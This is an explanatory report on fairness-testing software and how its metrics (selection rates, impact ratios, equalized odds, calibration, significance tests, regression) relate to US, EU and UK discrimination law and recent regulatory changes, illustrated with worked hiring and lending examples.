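# Fairness analysis software for regulators, auditors and compliance officers: what discrimination law needs from it

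## What do fairness tools measure, and what does discrimination law ask?

Fairness analysis software measures how an automated decision system treats different groups of people. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely makes, a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, accept a tenant or interview a job applicant. Computer scientists developed most of the measures and most of the software, largely for their own use. Chen et al. (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, noted that the available tools tend to require programming skills, even though compliance officers, policymakers and lawyers also have a stake in the results. An easier interface would solve only part of the problem, because whether a system breaks discrimination law depends on several questions that a fairness score doesn't settle.

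### A hiring tool in numbers

A tool that screens applicants for a warehouse job might use two programs. One extracts education and work history from each CV, and the other scores how likely the applicant is to do the job well. Everyone who scores above a cut-off gets an interview. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) report in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that there are over 250 commercial AI tools for human resources, and that the parts of a single hiring system often come from different vendors.

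The interview is the favourable decision here. Protected characteristics are the traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age and disability. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. (The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US hiring cases, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.)

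Selection rates don't show how often the tool makes mistakes. Suppose also that 60 people in each group would do the job well. The tool advances 45 of the 60 capable men but only 30 of the 60 capable women, along with 5 of the 40 unsuitable applicants in each group. Rejecting a capable applicant is a false negative, and advancing an unsuitable one is a false positive. The false negative rate is then 15 in 60, or 25%, for men and 30 in 60, or 50%, for women. The false positive rate is 5 in 40, or 12.5%, for both.

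Error rates are easy to misread because the programmer chooses what "positive" means. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) use the example of a court deciding whom to detain before trial. If detention is the positive decision, a false positive is someone jailed needlessly, whereas in the warehouse case it is someone interviewed despite being unqualified. Error rates also depend on how every applicant would have performed, which employers rarely know because they never see rejected applicants at work. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for monitoring a large European job platform, including a transparent rule for deciding which candidates count as qualified.

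### Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration

A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors between groups. Most of the common metrics are based on one of three conditions. In the formulas below, A is the applicant's group, D = 1 means the applicant gets an interview, S is the score, and Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well.

Demographic parity holds when all groups have the same selection rate:

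P(D = 1 | A = women) = P(D = 1 | A = men)

The warehouse tool fails this condition, with rates of 35% and 50%. The condition does not depend on ability, so an employer who chose people at random would satisfy it, apart from chance differences.

Equalized odds brings ability in, by comparing capable applicants with capable applicants and unsuitable ones with unsuitable ones:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = women) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = men), for y = 0 and y = 1

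This criterion requires the false positive and false negative rates to be the same for every group. The tool meets it for false positives but not for false negatives, because a capable woman is twice as likely as a capable man to be rejected.

Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a cut-off:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = women) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = men), for every score s

A risk score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, did not meet this standard in data from Broward County, Florida. Fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five.

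Software usually reports how far a system departs from one of these conditions, as a difference or a ratio. A system that does well on one condition may do badly on another, and when the groups' underlying rates differ, it generally cannot satisfy all of them.

### The legal categories

Disparate treatment is one of the two main theories of discrimination in US law. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes it as intentional harm based on race, sex, disability or another forbidden motive. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who announces that he dislikes having women in the workplace and will hire a man. Software can carry out the same sort of policy. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic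 Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 US enforcement actions, including one against the tutoring company iTutor. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the case ended in a settlement.

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a protected group, even if there was no bad motive. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer might argue that staff have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants might reply that shorter staff could use step stools.

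EU and UK law both distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. For employment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) defines both terms for religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation; other EU laws cover race and sex. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of one of these grounds. The European Commission (2014) gives the example of an employer in financial trouble who dismisses only people over 50. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. For example, requiring all staff to work on Saturdays would disadvantage observant Jews, so an employer would have to justify the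 requirement.

The American and European pairs correspond only roughly. Intention is central to disparate treatment, but the directive's definition of direct discrimination does not mention it. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) observes that algorithms typically discriminate through proxies, variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, so indirect discrimination probably matters more for them.

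### From a disparity to a finding

Several of these legal terms changed meaning when computer scientists adopted them. Corbett-Davies and Goel argued in 2018 that the prevailing definitions of fairness typically do not match legal understandings of it. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), Xiang and Raji compared the terms one by one as used in machine-learning papers and in US law.

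| Term | Common use in machine-learning papers | US law, according to Xiang and Raji |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | An unjust correlation between a protected characteristic and outcomes or errors | Turns mainly on motive, intent to exclude and causation, with rules that vary by domain |
| Protected group | Minorities and marginalised groups | On race and sex the law is symmetric; white men brought several landmark cases |
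| Disparate treatment | The model uses a protected characteristic | Someone acted with discriminatory intent |
| Disparate impact | Outcomes differ between groups | A difference in outcomes is the first step; liability depends on justification and alternatives |

The entry on disparate treatment is the most debatable, because people choose a system's inputs and cut-offs. Xiang and Raji reason that an algorithm cannot have intentions, and they doubt that disparate treatment applies to the non-human parts of a system. But if the EEOC's allegations against iTutor were right, somebody chose cut-offs of 55 for women and 60 for men, and a court could examine that person's motives in the ordinary way. The entry on disparate impact is less open to this objection, because the law's later steps are explicit.

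*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still uses "disparate impact" loosely. It calls the ratio of two selection rates the disparate impact ratio, or "DI", and describes group metrics as "the right target for compliance". A compliance officer who reads "DI = 0.70" could easily mistake this ratio for a legal conclusion.

Before anyone can use the warehouse figures to answer the legal question, they must choose the comparison pool, meaning the people whose outcomes count. Suppose the job advertisement asked for two years' experience, that 70 of the men and 50 of the women had it, and that the tool advanced nobody without it. Among experienced applicants, the selection rates are 71% and 70%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.98. The disparity among all applicants remains, but its likely cause is the experience requirement rather than the scoring model.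 The cause matters because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, a US plaintiff must show that a specific practice produced the difference, and a statistical disparity alone does not create liability.

The employer may then justify the requirement, which in US law means showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. In the invented figures, 60 women could do the job well but only 50 had the experience, so the rule excluded at least 10 capable women, which gives some reason to doubt the justification. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, perhaps a short training course. Software can help with each of these steps, but none of them can be decided from the impact ratio.

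The same disparity can therefore be lawful in one workplace and unlawful in another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out most Black employees and had little to do with the work. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job. He and colleagues make a similar point about EU law and add that a court may find discrimination in a system that looks fair on a given metric. They still consider metrics valuable for spotting risk, which seems right.

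### Three users and their decisions

A compliance officer works for the company that builds or uses the system, and has to judge whether the company may deploy it. The best evidence on how compliance officers do this comes from US lending. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Compliance teams in US lending often have demographic data that the company keeps from its own model builders. However, several interviewees described the teams' role as advisory, with business executives free to reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Fear of a regulator's examination motivated the work more than fear of lawsuits did. The sample leaves out smaller lenders, and interviewees may have described their own compliance work too favorably.

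A compliance officer whose employer bought its hiring tool is probably in a worse position. Sharma and Molamohammadi find that employers often receive only high-level summaries from vendors and cannot inspect the algorithm, although they bear the legal liability. The vendor can inspect the algorithm but sees little of how the tool performs on each customer's applicants.

An auditor has to decide whether they can attest that a system meets the required criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) models this job on financial auditing. An outside auditor checks a system against published criteria, each precise enough to support an unambiguous opinion, and reports whether the system meets them. The auditor may test the system directly or examine evidence the company has prepared. Lam and colleagues prefer that auditors examine the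 company's evidence, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. However, this makes the audit depend more on what the company chooses to test and record.

Auditors have to negotiate for access, since companies cite trade secrets and privacy. For simple measurement, an auditor may not need to see inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers and found that more queries and more computing power improved estimates of the demographic parity gap more than access to the model's internals did. Those classifiers were trained on synthetic data, so the result is only suggestive for a commercial hiring system.

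Financial independence is the harder problem, because the company under audit often pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research in which financial auditors did poorer work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. *AI auditing* (2024) describes audits by several consultancies, including BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues work, as subordinate to client needs. But auditors also have a reason to be careful, since they may be legally liable for a false assurance.

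A regulator needs different evidence to open an investigation than to prove a case. A rough estimate of a disparity or a cluster of complaints may justify investigating, but proof has to withstand challenges from the opponent's experts. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after customers complained of discrimination, ran regression analyses on the lending decisions, and found no unlawful discrimination. Regulators have the strongest legal powers of the three users, including subpoenas and civil investigative demands. Even so, Chien and colleagues report that companies often give them incomplete or inconsistent information, either deliberately or because of poor record-keeping.

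How early a regulator sees a system depends on the field. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, and a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision. Financial regulators can examine lenders routinely, without suspecting a violation, and Black and colleagues attribute much of lenders' testing to those examinations. Politics also affects which cases regulators pursue. In 2025 the president ordered US federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, though private plaintiffs can still bring such claims under the main employment and housing statutes.

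## Which laws require a fairness test, and which only forbid discrimination?

Most discrimination laws forbid discrimination but do not require organisations to test for it. An employer can comply with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, without computing an impact ratio. Newer laws on automated decisions usually require paperwork, such as an assessment or a notice to the applicant, but seldom specify a fairness metric.

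### Four kinds of duty

Some laws prohibit discriminatory outcomes but require no test in advance. Under these laws, an organisation needs evidence when somebody sues or an agency investigates. Other laws prescribe a calculation, specifying the figures an organisation must work out and often the groups and formula it must use. A third kind requires the organisation to assess the risk of discrimination or keep relevant records, but normally lets it choose the method. Duties to disclose or explain require the organisation to tell the people affected that software was involved or why it turned them down.

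| Duty | Law | Who must comply | From | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of an outcome | US Title VII | Employers with 15 or more employees | 1965 | Nothing in advance; a justification if challenged |
| | EU equality directives, through national law | Employers; for race and sex, also sellers of goods and services | 2003 to 2008 | As above |
| | UK Equality Act 2010 | Employers, service providers and public bodies in Great Britain | October 2010 | As above |
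| Prescribed calculation | US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures | Employers under Title VII | 1978; withdrawal pending | Records showing selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group |
| | New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | July 2023 | A yearly independent bias audit and a public summary |
| | UK gender pay gap regulations | Employers with 250 or more staff | 2017 | Mean and median pay gaps, with related figures |
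| Assess and document | UK public sector equality duty | Public authorities, and others carrying out public functions | April 2011 | Evidence that they considered equality before deciding |
| | California's employment regulations | Employers with five or more employees | October 2025 | Four years of records, including data from automated systems |
| | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for most Annex III uses | Risk management, checks of data for bias, technical documentation |
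| Disclose or explain | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | 1977 | Specific reasons for refusing credit |
| | Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | January 2026 | Notice that they use AI in employment decisions |
| | Colorado's amended AI law | Developers and deployers | 1 January 2027 | Notices, explanations of adverse decisions, access to human review |

Several of these laws impose more than one kind of duty. The Illinois law, for example, prohibits discriminatory effects and requires a notice.

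Complying with one of these laws is no defence to a claim under another. A New York employer whose bias audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and satisfy the city's audit law, but that figure can also give a rejected applicant useful evidence for a Title VII claim. The UK pay gap regulations likewise require covered employers to report their gap, but a large gap is not in itself unlawful.

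### US agencies have moved further than US statutes

Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 contains the president's instruction to "deprioritize enforcement", which ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) quotes. The order also made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, followed within months. According to a letter to its chair from Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education and workforce committee, the agency announced in September 2025 that it would end disparate-impact investigations. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* describes an enforcement plan through 2029 that prioritizes disparate treatment. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing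 that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In July 2026 the Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

How much each retreat matters depends on where the prohibition comes from. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so neither an executive order nor an agency can remove it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers renting, selling and home loans, also allows disparate-impact claims. Congress has changed neither statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. The law firm Littler reminds employers that state law allows disparate-impact claims too.

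The schools rule had a much weaker legal basis. It implemented Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Because only the government could enforce the rule, rescinding it removed most of the protection.

### The dispute over lending

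The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) falls somewhere in between. It forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this ban covers disparate impact. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the regulation in 2011, reversed that position in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which says the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes the change as a first in the Act's nearly 50-year history.

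The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It argues mainly that, as it reads the Supreme Court's cases, a statute supports disparate-impact claims when its wording refers to the consequences of an action. Title VII has such wording, since it covers practices that "adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, but ECOA has no comparable phrase.

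Consumer advocates answered that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which does not refer to effects either. The CFPB had anticipated this argument, noting that section 805 sits beside another provision that does refer to effects, whereas nothing in ECOA does. That distinction is reasonable, though the Court has not held that a statute must contain such wording to allow disparate-impact claims.

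The advocates also pointed to the Act's clause on punitive damages, which directs courts to consider whether a violation was intentional. They took this to mean that some violations are unintentional. But a lender can break the Act by accident without discriminating, for instance by sending a refusal notice late, so the clause is weaker evidence than they suggest.

The critics' best evidence is a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited the Supreme Court's employment cases as guides. Supporters of the rule replied that the report came two years after Congress chose the operative words. That reply is weaker because Congress re-enacted the whole 1974 Act in 1976, as the CFPB acknowledges in its own account of the history.

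Courts have mostly sided with the rule's critics so far, without much analysis. Commenters on the rule reported that the Ninth Circuit has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and that the Sixth and D.C. Circuits have assumed it does without deciding the question. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

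The two sides also disagree about policy. The CFPB worries that the threat of disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, and discourages them from trying cheaper or more innovative methods. Some supporters add that considering race in this way amounts to unconstitutional racial balancing. Credit unions complained that examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently and changed their approach from one examination to the next.

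Opponents replied that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders balancing by race, and that credit applicants, unlike college applicants, do not compete for a fixed number of places. Former agency leaders made a similar constitutional argument in response to a June 2026 Justice Department opinion on employment. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they said the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's two prohibitions as compatible.

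For automated lending, the most important disagreement is over what a ban on disparate treatment alone fails to cover. Supporters of the rule pointed out that a lender who deliberately uses a proxy for race is still liable. Opponents answered that intent is hard to prove, especially when a model decides. A model can learn a proxy that nobody chose, and if the CFPB is right about the Act, a rejected borrower who can show only the effect would have no claim under the Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer law group NCLC, treats the rule as the end of serious fair lending enforcement by the agency.

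Lenders may keep testing anyway. An industry commenter who supported the rule expected its effects to be limited, because lenders must still comply with the Fair Housing Act and state law. Another commenter thought that banks' compliance programmes would hardly change. There is some reason to doubt these predictions, because the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed feared examiners more than lawsuits, and examiners have stepped back.

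The rule did not change lenders' duty under ECOA to give a refused applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, whether or not they used a model to make the decision.

### How far has the EEOC's withdrawal gone?

Four federal agencies, including the EEOC, jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and set out how an employer can show that a test with an adverse impact is still job related. The EEOC is trying to withdraw them but had not finished as of the most recent reports.

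The agency's regulatory agenda divides the work into two items. The law firm Ogletree explains that the item on the interpretive parts of the guidelines has reached the final rule stage, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had come out when it wrote. The agenda is a forecast and has no legal force. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review, which is the furthest step on record and normally one of the last before publication. A compliance officer should therefore treat the guidelines as still in place in early December 2026, and check the Federal Register before relying on them.

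On 24 June 2026 the White House's regulatory office renewed the EEOC's approval to require records under the guidelines, without changes, until 30 June 2029, even though the Justice Department had called the same guidelines unlawful 15 days earlier. The renewal began as a routine request under the previous administration and attracted no public comments in its first 60 days, so it probably doesn't mean the government has changed its mind. Still, DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, advises federal contractors to treat the requirement to collect applicants' demographic data as fully in effect.

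Withdrawal by the EEOC "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application" of the guidelines, according to the abstract for the agenda item, which National Law Review quotes. One of those agencies, OPM (the federal government's personnel office), removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July 2026.

Withdrawing the EEOC's guidelines would have a modest direct legal effect on private employers. Under Title VII, the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so its guidelines never had the force of the statute, though courts have often followed them. Without the guidelines, employers would still face disparate-impact claims, but they would lose a familiar account of which disparities are worrying and how to justify them.

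### The states have filled some of the gap

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to software that screens, ranks or assesses workers, including software that an outside firm runs for the employer. The rules do not require bias testing, but they make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. The quality, scope, recency and results of the test are also relevant, as is the employer's response to the results.

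This gives employers a strong reason to test, and also to act on what they find. A recent, thorough test that found no problem should help in court, but a test that found a large disparity the employer ignored may hurt the employer's case more than having no test. The rules require employers to keep relevant records, including data from the automated system, for four years.

New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025, about eight months after the president's order. The rules set out how such claims work under the state's Law Against Discrimination in employment, housing, credit and public accommodations, and they explicitly mention automated decision tools. A lender in New Jersey can therefore face a disparate-impact claim over a credit card, even though the CFPB no longer recognises such claims under ECOA.

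Illinois HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics, and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. Like the California rules, it does not specify a metric. The zip code ban is unusual because software can partly check it by inspecting a model's inputs, although a model might reconstruct location from other variables.

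As passed, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most demanding law. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments at least once a year. The legislature postponed the Act, then made it less demanding in a 2026 rewrite, before any of those duties applied.

Colorado's amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments and mainly requires disclosure. A deployer must tell people when the software plays a material part in an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain why and give them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. Developers must give deployers the documentation they need. Colorado's older discrimination statutes still apply to the decisions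 themselves, but companies no longer have a general duty to check for discrimination beforehand.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's equality directives forbid direct and indirect discrimination but do not require a calculation. Member states must pass their own laws to carry out the directives, so an employer in Dublin must follow Irish law. EU rules on race and sex apply to goods and services as well as to work, but the 2000 directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment and training. A bank whose scoring model disadvantages older borrowers might therefore break the law in one member state but not in another.

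The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to requiring a fairness test. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. A provider of such a system must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers that deploy these systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The Act sets no threshold, so the provider must choose a metric and be ready to defend the choice.

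These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved most of the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. (The same regulation added Article 4a, on using special category data to detect bias.) The postponement did not change the equality directives, so an employer whose hiring software discriminates in 2026 is liable even though its supplier doesn't yet have to document a bias check.

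Since 2018, EU data protection law has required an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. It also gives people who face certain fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers nine protected characteristics and applies to employment, services, housing, education and public functions. Northern Ireland has its own legislation. The Act prohibits private companies from discriminating but places no general duty on them to test for discrimination.

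Public authorities must also meet the public sector equality duty. When they carry out their functions, they must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty concerns how an authority reaches its decisions, so an authority can breach it even if nobody proves that the outcome was discriminatory.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The supplier had refused to share details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. In practice, the police had to seek evidence about bias, either directly or from an independent source, even though the statute does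 not specify any metrics.

### What this means for software

The same system can need different tests depending on where it operates, what it decides and when. Suppose a lender uses one scoring model across the United States for both mortgages and credit cards. A disparity in mortgage approvals can support a claim under the Fair Housing Act in any state. For a disparity in credit card approvals, a New Jersey applicant can rely on state law. In a state without a similar rule, the claim may depend on whether a court accepts the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Car loans can differ again, because the Federal Reserve Board still writes the ECOA rules for many car dealers and the CFPB's amendment does not change those rules.

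The software needs to record which law it applied, which version of that law, and which decisions it tested. A result that reads only "passed the US lending test" would be useless to this lender's compliance officer. The software should also store the date of the test separately from the dates of the decisions, because applicants have five years to sue under ECOA. A court in 2030 could still be reviewing applications the lender refused before the CFPB's rule took effect.

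The version of the rule also matters for a lender's defence. ECOA protects lenders that acted in good faith and in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if the agency later rescinds the rule or a court strikes it down. It is debatable whether this would protect a lender that stopped testing after July 2026, but any lender that makes that argument will have to show which version of the rule was in force on the day of each decision.

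The four-fifths rule creates the same problem for hiring software. An auditor might sign a report in December 2026 stating that a tool falls below the threshold in the Uniform Guidelines. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines a month later, the statement will still be correct under the rule the auditor applied. But if the software updates its built-in rules and overwrites the old label, a later reader will not be able to tell whether the auditor made a mistake or the law changed.

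European users will also need to know the system's history. The AI Act's high-risk duties will generally not apply to a private company's system that was on the market before those duties took effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. In 2028, two employers could be using the same recruitment model, one in an old release and the other in a redesigned one, and only the redesigned release might come with the required bias documentation. The test record therefore has to specify both the exact model release and the exact rule.

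## How is a disparity proved in US law, and which steps can software compute?

A disparate impact claim under Title VII has three steps: a disparity caused by a particular practice, the employer's defence of business necessity, and a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the statute in the same order, although it would make every step harder for applicants.

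| Step | Who must prove it | What software can compute | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific practice causes a disparity | Applicants | Selection rates, impact ratios, significance tests, regressions | Who belongs in the comparison pool, what to control for, how large a gap matters |
| Business necessity | Employer | How well scores predict performance at work | Whether the performance measure is sound, and whether the prediction justifies the disparity |
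| Less discriminatory alternative | Applicants | The disparity and accuracy of other models or cut-offs | Whether an alternative meets the employer's needs at a reasonable cost |

### The burden of proof

If the evidence at a step is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. Weak statistics therefore hurt the applicants at the first step, and a weak study of the test's accuracy hurts the employer at the second.

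For a short time, the Supreme Court also placed the burden of persuasion at the second step on applicants. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were non-white while most of the company's other workers were white. The Court ruled that these percentages could not establish a case because they did not take into account who had applied for the other jobs or could do them. It feared that employers facing such claims would adopt racial quotas. The Court also held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason, and that the workers must then persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress overrode this second holding in 1991, and the employer must now persuade the court that its reason is adequate.

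Congress kept the requirement to identify the specific practice that causes a disparity, which is difficult when software has several parts. If the program that extracts work history in the warehouse example misreads CVs with career breaks, the extraction causes the disparity, and applicants need records of what it passed to the scoring program to show this. If nobody can separate the elements of a decision process for analysis, Title VII lets applicants challenge the process as a whole. An employer whose vendor keeps no intermediate records may therefore have to defend the entire system.

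### One table of applicants, several answers

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for two jobs at the same company, and the same software selects applicants for both.

| | Job A | Job B | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Women selected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 110 of 400 (27.5%) |

Taken together, the figures look bad for the employer. The impact ratio is 0.69. A significance test asks how easily chance could produce such a gap if sex made no difference, and a common version divides the gap by its standard error:

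z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone combined. The result is about 4.1. Statisticians usually call a gap significant when z exceeds 1.96. Chance alone would produce a z that large about once in 20 times, and a z of 4.1 about once in 20,000.

Within each job, however, men and women have the same selection rate. Women did worse overall because three-quarters of them applied for job B, where the software rejects most applicants of either sex. If the applicants are challenging the scoring model, the sensible comparison is within each job, and their claim fails at the first step.

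The same table could support a different claim. Suppose the employer's website recommended a job to each visitor, and people applied for whichever job it recommended. The challenged practice is now the recommendation, and the favourable outcome is a recommendation for job A. The website recommended job A to 67% of the men and 25% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.375. Controlling for the job would remove from the analysis the disparity that the recommendation caused.

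Combining jobs can also hide a disparity. Suppose that 400 men apply as the women in the table did, with 100 applications to job A and 300 to job B, and are selected at the same rates of 50% and 20%. Suppose also that 400 women send 300 applications to job A and 100 to job B, and are selected at lower rates of 40% and 10%. The women's overall selection rate would be 32.5% and the men's 27.5%, even though women were selected at a lower rate in both jobs.

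The right comparison pool therefore depends on which practice the applicants are challenging, and the spreadsheet doesn't record that. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a fire department that recruits from all of New York City to serve Brooklyn. An analyst could compare its firefighters with the population of the city or of the borough. Courts have rejected some claims because the pool was too broad, but they have let some challenges to criminal record checks go ahead on general population statistics. Software can calculate the disparity for every plausible pool, which at least shows a compliance officer how much the result depends on the choice.

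### Regression and the Apple Card

Two jobs are easy to separate by hand. With dozens of relevant factors, analysts usually turn to regression, which estimates the gap between groups while holding other variables constant. For the applicant table, the simplest version is:

chance of selection = a + b × (woman) + c × (job A)

The terms in brackets equal 1 when the description fits and 0 otherwise. The value of b is −12.5 percentage points if the analyst leaves out the job and zero if the analyst includes it. When the job is included, c is 30 points, because applicants for job A do that much better regardless of sex. Both calculations are correct, so an expert witness has to defend the choice of control variables more than the arithmetic.

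Complaints about the Apple Card alleged that its algorithm treated women worse than men, and New York's financial regulator tested the allegation with regression. Chien and colleagues classify the case as one alleging that an algorithm explicitly used a protected characteristic. Regression suits such allegations fairly well. If a lender treats women worse because they are women, a gap between men and women should remain after the analyst controls for their credit records.

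A finding of no discrimination, like the one in that case, depends on which variables the analyst controls for. Two spouses who share a household income can receive different credit limits because one has a shorter credit history, and a regression that controls for credit history will attribute the difference to it. The second and third steps address whether the lender should rely so heavily on credit history. An analyst who controls for everything the model uses may find no gap because the regression has reproduced the model. A regulator should ask for the gap before and after each group of controls is added, as well as the final coefficient.

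### When the four-fifths rule and significance tests disagree

The four-fifths rule dates from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. The Supreme Court decided *Griggs* in 1971, so it could not have endorsed the rule in that case, although Chien and colleagues write that it did. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies will generally not treat a ratio above 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but such a ratio can still count if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms".

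A ratio measures how large a gap is, while a significance test measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. The two can easily lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Likely range of the ratio (95%) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.33 to 1.47 | 1.0 |
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.97 | 2.1 |
| 25,000 of 50,000 | 24,000 of 50,000 | 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 6.3 |

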